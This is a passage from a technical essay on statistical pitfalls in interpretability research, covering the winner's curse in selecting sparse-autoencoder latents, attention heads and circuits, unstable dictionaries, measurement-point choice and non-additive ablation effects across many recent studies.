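The next two studies found smaller effects, and some of the held-out tests were too small to confirm them. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE latents that are more active when a model is unsure and when it is wrong. They used the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and kept half for the final measurement. The search in Llama-3.1-8B began with about 1.05 million latents across all 32 layers.

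1. On the discovery half, they tested every latent for higher activity on unsure answers than on confident ones, and on wrong answers than on right ones. With a threshold of 0.05 and no correction for multiple comparisons, 102 latents passed both tests.
2. They suppressed each of the 102 separately, still on the discovery half, and kept the 55 whose removal made the model more confident without lowering its accuracy.
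3. They suppressed all 55 together on the held-out half.

The model's accuracy on the held-out half rose from 61.91% to 63.01%, a gain of about 77 questions. As a control, the team put random latents through the same screen. Suppressing these gave an accuracy of 61.96%, so passing the screen was not enough to produce the gain.

Such a control is useful because even a lenient screen favours estimates that are too high by chance. In Hu and Tang's example, a single candidate that does harm equal to one standard error appears harmless or beneficial about 16% of the time. When it does, its estimate is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. A screen like the one in step 2 can therefore let through some harmful latents.

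Patel and colleagues don't report the joint effect of the 55 latents on the discovery half, so the size of the decline is unknown. The separate effects from step 2 are no substitute, because their sum may differ from the effect of suppressing all 55 latents at once.

In Gemma-2-9B, 39 latents passed the screen and accuracy rose from 67.65% to 67.85%, or by about 14 questions. The team gives no confidence intervals. If suppression switched 5% of the answers between right and wrong, the standard error of the change would be

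$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05}{7021}} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}$$

Llama's gain of 1.10 points would then be about four standard errors from zero, and Gemma's gain of 0.20 would be less than one standard error from zero. The team also applied the latents to other tests without reselecting them. In three such transfers, Llama gained 0.70 to 0.81 points and Gemma gained 0.16 to 0.63. It is encouraging that all six results were gains, but two of the three transfers for each model use the same set of latents, so they are not independent confirmations of the search.

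In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, while steering it towards an unrelated topic. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer.

To find latents involved in the recovery, the researchers shuffled the model's normal answers to 38 questions so that each answer followed the wrong question. They then searched an SAE's dictionary for latents whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs, and found 26. Ablating all 26 reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, a relative fall of 27%. When they ablated random latents of similar activity instead, the rate was 4.2%.

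The search had used the same 38 questions, so McKenzie and colleagues repeated the ablation on 20 new ones. The recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a 24% reduction. The paper describes the reduction on new questions as 30% to 45%, but this range fits only two further tests, in which the team ablated 18 of the latents and then the other 8.

The relative fall is close to the original 27%, but it is based on very few responses. With about 239 responses in each condition, the rates correspond to 12 recoveries without ablation and 9 with it. The difference of 1.2 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in recoveries to an almost complete loss of them. A test with an 80% chance of detecting such a fall would need about 4,600 responses per condition, nearly as many as the original experiment had. The team also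 didn't ablate random latents on the new questions, so the result has no control.

The original estimate was probably not much inflated. The team chose the latents for their activity while the model read unsteered answers, and noise in that score should have little to do with noise in the later measurement of whether a steered model recovers. The two measurements did use the same questions, and the new questions were meant to test whether that overlap mattered.

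### Effects that repeat without being specific

An effect can survive on new data and still not mean what the researchers thought. Huang also tested whether the five copying heads matter more for copying than for other tasks, using addition as the comparison. GPT-2 small got none of 200 sums right, but ablation can still lower the log-probability of the right answer. The five heads' average effect was 0.139 nats larger on copying than on addition, and ablating them did about two-thirds as much damage to addition as to copying. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats, but it varied so much that 7.8% of the sets had a difference at least as large as that of the chosen heads.

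Huang then repeated the experiment with 500 prompts per task, having committed to report the result whatever it was. The effect on copying was again larger than for any of the control sets, but the difference between the tasks fell from 0.139 to 0.056 nats, and 27% of random sets produced a difference at least as large.

Choosing the heads by a noisy score doesn't explain this decline. Huang picked them for their effect on copying in one set of prompts and measured the difference between tasks on other prompts, so the search didn't bias the figure of 0.139 upward. That figure may have been an imprecise estimate. Huang doesn't say whether the larger run picked the same heads, and a change of heads could also explain the decline, since the results for random sets show that the difference depends heavily on which heads are included. In DistilGPT2 the difference was much larger (0.492 nats) and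 clearly exceeded those for random sets.

Huang found another problem that held-out data would not reveal. An existing program for ablating heads set part of the attention block's output to zero, but that output already mixes the contributions of all the heads, so the program removed some of each. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. A mistake like this affects both halves of the data equally, so the wrong heads could easily pass a held-out test.

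Eftekharizadeh's largest effect repeated across the test data but failed a test of what it depended on. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction for the expert's option scored 0.0028 (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035). This is only about 0.3% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion, but it is clearly above zero and clearly larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations.

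Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect, even though the new direction had no consistent connection with the expert's choice. Most of the effect therefore came from something other than the information the original direction was supposed to carry. Erasing either direction removed a similar amount from the activations, so a difference in intervention strength doesn't explain the result. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared.

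One result did pass the controls. In Llama-3.2-1B, Eftekharizadeh replaced the activations' component along the direction with the value it has when the expert names another option. This scored 0.00047 on the test data, well above both controls. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, and a larger change can have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

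### Noise and the spread of true effects

The table gives the main result of each search. Some figures cover several models or attributes.

| Study | Candidates | Selection rule | Effect on selecting data | Effect on held-out data | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbani | 1,024 heads | Highest correlation | 0.45 to 0.74 | 0.21 to 0.63 | Shuffled labels, luckiest 5%: above 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Eftekharizadeh | Layers of Llama-3.2-1B | Best recovery of the expert's option | 0.0018 | −0.0006 | No clear effect on selecting data |
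| Huang | 144 heads | Five largest ablation effects | Not reported | 0.412 nats | 0.029 nats |
| Merrill and Srivastava | About 800 to 1,900 heads | Smallest set reaching 50% | At least 50% | 45.5% to 75.4% | Mostly below 15% |
| Patel and colleagues (Llama) | 1.05 million latents | Activity, then a screen | Not reported | +1.10 points | +0.05 points |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Latents of one SAE | Difference in activity | 3.8% to 2.8% | 5.0% to 3.8% | 3.8% to 4.2%, original questions only |

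The number of candidates doesn't predict which effects held up. The search over a million latents in Llama produced a gain on new questions, while the effects of the heads selected from 1,024 in Mistral-7B all shrank. This fits the normal model, in which the share of a measured effect that remains depends on the noise relative to the spread of true effects.

Robbani's results allow a rough test of this explanation within one study. The model predicts that a winner falls towards the average head rather than towards zero, so the comparison uses the share of its lead over the average head that it keeps. The winner for religion and party kept 75% to 80% of its lead, depending on the test. The winner for race and religion kept only 59% on new wording and 24% on new groups.

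Robbani also counted how often each head won when the search used a random half of the groups. If the noise is small compared with the differences between heads, the same head should keep winning. For religion and party, one head won 87 of 200 times. For race and religion, no head won more than 22 times. Race and religion also had the larger decline, as the model predicts for a less stable winner.

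The score alone would be a poor guide. The winner for education and income lost the smallest share of its score, but the average head already scored 0.48 on that pair. The winner kept between 51% and 76% of its lead over the average head, no better than the winner for religion and party.

Age and party fit the explanation less well. In Mistral-7B, scores for this pair varied little between versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.05, yet the winner's score fell from 0.74 to 0.59 on new wording. Part of the decline may come from reading the activations with one wording instead of averaging over four, but Robbani's figures don't show how much.

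The heads in Huang's study fit the model well, because their ranking hardly changed between the two halves of the data. The early effect in Llama-3.2-1B fits more loosely. It was only about 2.2 standard errors from zero, so a large exaggeration would not be surprising. But the change that reversed its sign was larger than sampling noise usually produces, so noise in the choice of questions may not fully explain it.

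The card-game heads are closer to a few large effects among many small ones. In most models, they reduced the probability of deceptive sentences several times as much as random heads did, so luck can't have contributed much to their selection. The copying heads in *Copying Before Suppression* exceeded their controls by an even wider margin. But a large held-out effect shows only that much of the original effect survived, and we can't tell how much it shrank without the effect on the data used for selection. An effect that had fallen from 2 to 1.092 would look the same in the published results.

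McKenzie and colleagues chose their latents using one measurement and reported another, so even a small effect should persist when measured again if the chance errors in the two measurements are mostly unrelated. Their result on new questions is consistent with this, but 12 recoveries against 9 is also consistent with many other explanations.

These six studies can't show how often effects shrink in interpretability research, or by how much on average, because all six teams held out data, which suggests more care than usual, and their scores range from correlations to changes in accuracy. A better test of the explanation would report every candidate's effect on both sets of data, so that readers could estimate the noise and the spread separately. Huang comes closest to this by reporting a rank correlation.

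## Other reasons an effect shrinks

The winner's curse comes from noise in the data used for selection, so the effect should shrink as soon as a team re-measures the winning feature on fresh prompts of the same kind. Most replications also change something besides the prompts, for example by using a different model, a newly trained SAE or another token position. Any of these changes can shrink an effect that the first team estimated correctly.

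If the effect of a feature that the team named in advance shrinks, that suggests a cause other than selection, because selection can't have inflated the first estimate. If it shrinks about as much as the effect of the top feature from a search, the conditions have probably changed.

### Different prompts

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish new prompts from new wording. They looked for circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models by scoring every edge and keeping those with the largest scores. When they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from one template, the selected edges differed somewhat between samples. A more exact scoring method gave circuits that agreed at least as well across samples, and often better, so part of the difference came from error in the usual method.

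Changing the prompt wording mattered more. Wu and colleagues found the most important edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, written in several templates. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

A part selected on one group of templates could therefore have a large, accurately measured effect there but almost none on the other group. Testing more prompts from the first group would not reveal this, but a team can detect it by repeating the search on the second group. If a different part wins, and its effect holds up on further prompts from the second group, the model probably handles the two groups differently. An effect can also rise when the prompts change, as it did for one model's deception heads on tasks outside the card game, whereas the winner's curse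 on average only lowers it.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that a test on data from the same source can completely miss a probe's dependence on wording. The study examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a probe is the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test minus its average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six phrasings of each kind of prompt, which made 36 pairs, and put the same tasks in all of them.

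Noël compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions built from the same pair of phrasings but different halves of the tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for two directions built from different pairs. A team that held out tasks but kept the same pair of phrasings would conclude that its direction was almost perfectly stable.

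The phrasing also changed the conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and the probe's score was 0.94 with one pair of phrasings, −0.02 with another and −0.82 with a third. Four models are very few for a correlation, but noise in the scored items doesn't explain the reversal, because each pair gave a similar trend on separate halves of those items. Noël also estimated how reliably the score ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.018 with one pair of phrasings. Using unlimited tasks would raise that only to 0.021, while using unlimited phrasings would raise it to 0.54.

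### A different model or training seed

Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the next line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the last word of the next line only when the researchers intervened at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for a planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

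In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs whose latents can write to several layers. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the plot of effect against token position had the same shape as Anthropic's, flat except for a single spike. But the spike was at or next to the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the rhyme. Intervening at the newline had no effect on the rhyme.

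These prompts ended just before the rhyming word, so the models had little left to plan. Jacopin also cut the prompt at the newline, steered the models at that point and let them write the whole line. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, 703 of 720 lines began with the injected word, so the intervention worked on the next token, but it did not change the rhyme at the end of the line.

In a final test without a transcoder, Jacopin replaced all of the newline's activations in Gemma 2 2B with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of its third line, which set a different rhyme. The model then ended 11 of 1,260 lines with the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain.

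The winner's curse is a poor explanation for this failure, because selection would not move an effect from the newline to the end of the prompt. Model size is a better candidate. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the open models, and other researchers have found that planning gets stronger with scale. Jacopin reports no sign of a plan at the newline in the open models, but does not claim that Anthropic was wrong about Claude. Patching larger open models in the same way would test this explanation.

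The same function can be in different parts of models that differ only in their training seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied heads that attend to the previous token in nine training runs of each of four Pythia models. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 steps in every run, but their locations varied considerably more than their timing. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so ablating "head 3 of layer 11" in a second run may have no effect even if that run has an equivalent head elsewhere. A fair replication requires searching the new model for a head with the same function, then measuring that head on held-out prompts, because the new search can also produce a winner's curse.

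### An unstable dictionary

The features an SAE learns can change even when the language model stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on identical data in the same order, varying only the random initial weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with its closest counterpart in another and counted a pair as shared if both the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it had a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one, and some of these had clear interpretations.

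Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents in separately trained SAEs and argue that suitable design and training can make dictionaries consistent. Many features could still be unstable, because an average similarity of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of features match. For example, if 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, the average would be 0.80.

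The two groups also disagree about design. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of latents to be active at once, were less stable than an older type. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, where the true features were known, TopK SAEs recovered those features much better than the older type (a similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.63). That test used dictionaries of exactly the right size, which nobody can ensure for a real language model.

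Suppose a team trains a new SAE, finds the latent closest to a published one, and measures a smaller effect on new prompts. The team can check whether the change of SAE is responsible by steering with the published direction on the same prompts, which doesn't require the original SAE. If the published direction keeps its effect and the new latent has a weaker one, the change of SAE caused the loss.

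### A different measuring point

A latent is usually active on many tokens, so researchers who ablate it have to choose where to measure the effect. They often pick the token where the latent is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the dictionary, so researchers using different dictionaries may measure the same latent at different tokens.

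Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma 2 2B from the same initial weights, so that latents with the same number could be compared. On average, two of the SAEs gave the same token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the tokens where each latent was active. Pairs of SAEs that Google had released for the model gave the same token for only 30% to 48% of their matched latents.

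The choice of token matters because a latent's effect varies widely between tokens. This variation accounted for 67% of the variance in Noël's measurements, more than the differences between latents and between SAEs combined. When tokens were chosen separately for each SAE, 7.6% of the variance seemed to come from differences between SAEs in the effects of particular latents. When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, this share became indistinguishable from zero. In Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% with another way of choosing the shared tokens. These comparisons cover only latents that were active at a common token in all six SAEs, about half of those tested in the first model and a third in Gemma 3 1B.

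When the number of text samples grew sixteenfold, agreement between the two SAEs on the token in Gemma 2 2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because there were more candidate tokens. More independent data reduces the winner's curse, so a disagreement that persists as the data grows points to another cause. Measuring both SAEs at the same tokens shows whether the choice of token causes the disagreement.

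### Features that follow words

A feature may respond to words that usually accompany a concept instead of to the concept itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for features that supposedly represent reasoning in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*. They ranked SAE latents by how much more active each was on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

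Solutions differ from web text in vocabulary as well as reasoning. Ma and colleagues therefore found the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and inserted a few of them into web text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became clearly more active, depending on the combination. Chance may have inflated this count, because it includes small increases and each latent was classified by its strongest response to several ways of inserting tokens. But in the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, 23% to 66% of latents showed a large increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is harder to attribute to chance.

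The team then examined 248 of the latents that had not responded to inserted tokens. A language model proposed what pattern each latent might detect, wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. All 248 failed this test. The test was demanding because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and even a useful but imperfect feature could fail. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents, none of which would pass alone.

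They also suggest why SAEs might favour such features. Many SAEs are trained with a penalty on activity, which sets small coefficients to zero. A recurring word such as "wait" contributes one large coefficient, but reasoning can take many forms, so its contribution may be divided among many directions. In their simplified model, with $k-1$ such directions, a typical coefficient has size $b/\sqrt{k-1}$, where $b$ is the overall strength of reasoning's contribution. A penalty of $\lambda$ removes every coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$. As $k$ grows, the penalty removes almost all of reasoning's contribution but leaves the word's coefficient in place.

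*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) gives a simpler example from Llama 3.1 8B. A latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because both words contain the token "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". Another latent, from an earlier layer, was active on text about coffee in English, German and Japanese, so not every coffee feature has this problem.

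A feature that responds to particular words rather than to a concept can pass a test on new solutions written in the same style, because the same words keep appearing. Its effect may then shrink on solutions in another style, which looks like an ordinary change of population. A team can tell the difference by varying the words and the concept separately. A feature that responds to the words will be active wherever they appear, even if the concept is absent, and inactive when the concept is expressed in other words.

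### When unlimited data doesn't help

An effect can also shrink because the first number was a prediction from a model fitted to the data, not a direct measurement of the chosen option. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) prove in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that such predictions can be far too high when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the truth. This holds even if a team splits its sample and has unlimited data.

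Their simple example has one quantity to choose, $t$, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from zero to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t_0$, then falls in a straight line to zero at $t = 1$. The data contain every value of $t$ equally often and have no noise. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin, $\hat f(t) = \hat\beta t$, and least squares gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}$$

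The line rises throughout, so the analyst chooses $t = 1$ and predicts an outcome of $\hat\beta$, but the true outcome there is zero.

Suppose, as an invented example, that $t$ is the steering strength and the rate of harmful answers rises by up to 20 points at $t = 0.9$ before the output turns into nonsense. The fitted line has a slope of 19, so the team would report an effect of 19 points at full strength, where the true effect is zero. The line would still look accurate because its typical error over all strengths is only 3.6 points. If the peak were even closer to 1, the line would fit better but overstate the effect at full strength by more.

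Splitting the data doesn't help because the second half gives the same line. The expected prediction for the chosen option is its true outcome plus the model's error at that option:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{prediction}] = f(\hat t) + R(\hat t)$$

where $\hat t$ is the chosen value and $R$ is the error of the model fitted to the second half. If the error came only from noise, it would average zero on fresh data. Here it is the same in both halves, and the analyst chose the point where it is largest.

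Bastani and colleagues show that a model of the right form can fail in a similar way if its fitting method pulls uncertain coefficients towards zero, though this error disappears with enough data. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with employment rates set so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Using standard methods, which predict each person's chance of a job in each city, they still estimated gains of about 60%.

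The result applies to steering when a team reports a predicted effect. A team might fit a curve to measurements at a few strengths and report its highest point, add up the separate effects of ten features to predict their joint effect, or report a gradient-based approximation instead of running the intervention. These predictions can easily be wrong because steering effects are often nonlinear. Jacopin found settings in which the effect rose with strength and then fell, and the best strength ranged from 1 to 25.

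The result doesn't apply if the team steers with the chosen feature at the chosen strength on held-out prompts and averages the scores, because that average doesn't depend on a fitted model. But the scores can still be systematically wrong, and fresh prompts will then repeat the error. For example, in Jacopin's count of rhymes for the Gemma setup described above, steering at the newline seemed to increase the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme from 21 to 38 out of 720. However, the injected word was "around", and a line that both began and ended with it counted as a success. When Jacopin counted only lines without the injected word, the number fell from 17 to zero. Scoring more poems the original way would only have made the apparent increase more statistically significant.

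A team can detect a bad prediction by running the chosen intervention on the original prompts. If the effect is already smaller than predicted there, new prompts can't be the cause. To detect a bad score, the team can read a sample of the outputs or score them another way.

### Finding where the effect was lost

A replication that changes the prompts and the model together can't show which change mattered. A team can change them in stages and record the loss at each one:

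1. Measure the selected feature on new prompts from the same source. If the prompts use templates, write new templates in the same way.
2. Measure it on prompts from a new source, such as messages from real users.
3. Measure the corresponding feature in a new model.

The feature, strength, token positions and grader should stay the same in the first two steps. In a new model the team has to find the feature and tune the strength again, so it should do this on separate prompts.

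In an invented example, a team searches 10,000 features, and the one with the largest effect raises the rate of harmful answers by 12 points. Each later measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

| Measurement | Effect (points) | Loss at this step | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used for selection | 12 | | |
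| New prompts, same source | 7 | 5 | Winner's curse |
| New source | 4 | 3 | Different population or surface words |
| New model | 1 | 3 | Different model, dictionary or measuring point |

The team can check the first attribution against the normal model. Suppose the estimates in the search had a standard error of 2 points and a standard deviation of 3.1 points across features. Noise made up $2^2/3.1^2$, or 42%, of their variance, so the winner's effect should shrink to about 58% of its estimate, or 7 points. Selection alone would produce about the loss the team observed. If the effect had fallen to 2 points instead, the team should look for an accidental change, such as a new version of the grader.

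The loss of 3 points at the second step is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. To test whether the feature responds to specific words, the team rewrites the prompts from the first source without the words that activate it most. If the effect falls from 7 points to about 4, surface words could account for the whole loss. If the effect stays at 7, the team can search again on the users' messages to see whether the model relies on other features there.

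The third step changes both the model and the dictionary. The team can separate the two effects by training a second SAE on the original model and steering with the latent closest to the selected one. Suppose this latent has an effect of 2 points on the users' messages, compared with 4 for the original direction. The change of dictionary then accounts for about 2 of the 3 points lost. The remaining 1-point drop is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the team has no clear evidence that the new model responds differently.

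## Claims that a capability sits in a few components

Many searches end with the claim that a capability sits in a small set of components. This claim can mean at least five different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it says about the set | Evidence it needs | How selection distorts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Altering it changes the behaviour | An ablation or patch on held-out prompts | Luck can make a useless set look effective |
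| Share | It accounts for most of the capability | Its joint effect on held-out prompts, divided by the size of the whole capability | The set's effect is too large, but the whole is not |
| Sufficiency | It is enough without the rest of the model | A test that ablates everything outside the set | The best of many tried sets looks too good |
| Specificity | It matters much less for other tasks | The same ablation on other tasks | The effect on the target task is too large, but the effects on other tasks are not |
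| Uniqueness | No other set would do | A different kind of search that finds no other working set | Noise changes the winners, so one true set can look like several |

Evidence for one claim may do little to support another. For example, the five copying heads in GPT-2 small had a clear effect on held-out prompts, but ablating them damaged addition about two-thirds as much as it damaged copying. The claim that components have an effect holds up best after selection, because the effect can shrink by half and still exist. The claim that they account for a certain share of the capability is more fragile because it depends on the size of the effect.

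### An evenly spread capability that looks concentrated

Suppose a capability is worth 100 points on some test, and 1,000 components contribute 0.1 points each. A team ablates each component separately, with independent errors of 0.5 points, and picks the ten with the largest estimates. The ten luckiest of 1,000 errors average about 2.65 standard errors, so the average estimate among the winners is

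$$0.1 + 2.65 \times 0.5 \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The ten estimates add up to about 14 points. The team would report that 1% of the components account for 14% of the capability, but the true share is 1%.

| Components chosen | Apparent share | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 14% | 1% |
| 100 | 98% | 10% |
| 300 | 204% | 30% |

The error gets worse as the list grows. The top 100 of the 1,000 components seem to account for nearly the whole capability. The top 300 seem to account for twice the capability, which is possible only because many components at the bottom of the ranking have negative estimates. A total above 100% suggests noise but doesn't prove it, because some components really do suppress a behaviour, like the two heads in GPT-2 small whose patching raised the logit difference.

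In the normal model described earlier, this is the case where true effects don't vary, so the winners' lead over the average component disappears on new prompts. The ten would then have a joint effect of about 1 point. A second search on new prompts would produce a top-ten list that has, on average, only 0.1 components in common with the first.

Two natural checks would miss the problem if the team ran them on the original prompts. If the errors come from the choice of prompts, ablating all ten components together would again lower performance by about 14 points. Ablating ten random components would lower it by about 1 point, which would make the chosen ten look special. Using 100 times as many independent prompts helps, reducing the noise to 0.05 points and the apparent share of the top ten to 2.3%.

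### When effects don't add up

The example assumed that ablating ten components together does as much damage as the ten separate ablations combined. Networks often break this rule. Take two components, A and B, that together produce a whole capability:

| How A and B work | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| B needs A's output | 100% | 100% | 100% |
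| Either is enough | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The separate losses add up to 100%, 200% or 0%, although the pair is responsible for the whole capability in each case. Adding separate effects can therefore give a badly wrong share even when every effect is measured perfectly.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen report such interactions in Pythia-410M. They built sets of attention heads one head at a time and scored each set as a whole. In the small pools of heads they checked, 17% to 31% of the additions lowered the set's score. This may be partly because their score penalises a set for changing the behaviour by more than intended.

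When either component is enough, the behaviour is overdetermined, meaning several separate pathways could each produce it. A backup pathway may be inactive until someone removes the main one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of the "hydra effect", in which ablating a head changes little because redundant pathways compensate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases, including backup heads for the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small and several parallel pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the same answer, each using information from a different part of the text.

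Ablation understates what a component does when the behaviour is overdetermined. If either A or B alone is enough to produce a behaviour, a search that ablates one component at a time will give both an estimate near zero, and components whose estimates are high by chance may top the ranking. Tests of sufficiency overstate a component's role instead. One team can keep A, ablate the rest and see the behaviour survive, while another team does the same with B, so the two teams find sufficient sets with no components in common.

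More prompts reduce noise, but they don't reveal a backup pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more targeted interventions, such as ablating A and B together. The compute needed grows quickly, because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and a model with 1,024 heads has more than half a million. Every pair is also a new candidate, so a search over pairs has many more chances to produce a winner by luck.

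### Circuits that change from search to search

If a capability depended on one small set of components, repeated searches should keep finding it. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one. They produced 330 circuits by varying the sample of prompts, the type of intervention, the scoring method and the rule for choosing edges. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 were in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. They report that only 7 edges were in more than 80% of the circuits, but their list of the most frequent edges shows four above that level.

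The circuits include different edges, but they all leave out the same 98.6% or so of the network's edges. The published counts imply an average of at least 42 edges per circuit, and 330 randomly drawn circuits of that size would have included about 11,000 different edges instead of 464. The searches used related methods, so a shared bias could explain some of this overlap. Still, the result is compatible with a capability that depends on a limited region of the network, even though the exact edges vary within that region.

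Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the sample of prompts alone affects which circuit is found. They resampled the original prompts 100 times, repeated the search each time, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 over eight combinations of model and task, which for two circuits of equal size means they share about 72% of their edges. It varied widely between combinations. The search found the same circuit every time for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, but the index averaged 0.33 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the year task.

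Changing the method could matter even more. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one set of choices gave a circuit of 10 edges, whose predictions differed from the full model's on 20% of prompts. Another gave a circuit of 28 edges, whose predictions differed on 19%. The two circuits shared only three edges but worked about equally well, which is evidence that neither is the unique circuit for the task. The name-prediction results from the same model are weaker evidence. Most of those circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on 69% of prompts, so their instability may only show that the searches failed.

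Méloux and colleagues note that instability alone doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid. Noise in the scores could make the list vary even if only one circuit were correct. To test uniqueness, a team needs to check whether the alternative sets of components work.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, attempted this in Mamba-2, a family of language models without attention, as part of a study with pre-registered interventions. Mamba-2 updates a compressed memory as it reads text. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly the current token overwrites that memory, and some gates respond strongly to boundaries such as the start of a text or a new line.

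The researchers chose one set of "specialist" heads, whose gates responded to the start of a text but not to the other types of token they tested, and a second set of the heads with the strongest gate activation. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, only 13 of the 254 heads in the second set were also specialists. The table shows how much ablating each set raised the model's loss, in nats, beyond the rise from ablating random sets of the same size.

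| Model | Tokens predicted | Specialists | Most active | Specialists without shared heads | Most active without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | Just after the start | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B | New lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B | Just after the start | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B | New lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Jiang and Zhang conclude that neither set is the only one behind the effect, and the table supports this. In every row, two sets with no heads in common both have a clear effect. In the first row, for example, these sets are the full set of specialists and the most active heads minus the shared ones. The shared heads still matter, because in every row but the last, one of the sets loses its advantage over random heads when they are removed. In the smaller model, the specialists' whole advantage seems to depend on 11 shared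 heads. The confidence intervals treat the sets as fixed, so they don't show how much the results would change if the researchers chose the heads again using other text.

Jiang and Zhang also found that the effects of ablation were not additive. When they ablated the specialists together with a group of heads that respond to two kinds of boundary, loss on new lines in the 2.7B model rose by 9.36 nats, compared with 6.63 for the sum of the two separate effects. On tokens just after the start of a text, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

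The specialists matter for retrieval as well as boundaries. Before ablation, the 2.7B model found a fact hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens in all 30 trials. With the specialists ablated, it found the fact in none. Ablating other heads with strong gate activation instead left its success rate at 100%.

### Many edge lists, one mechanism

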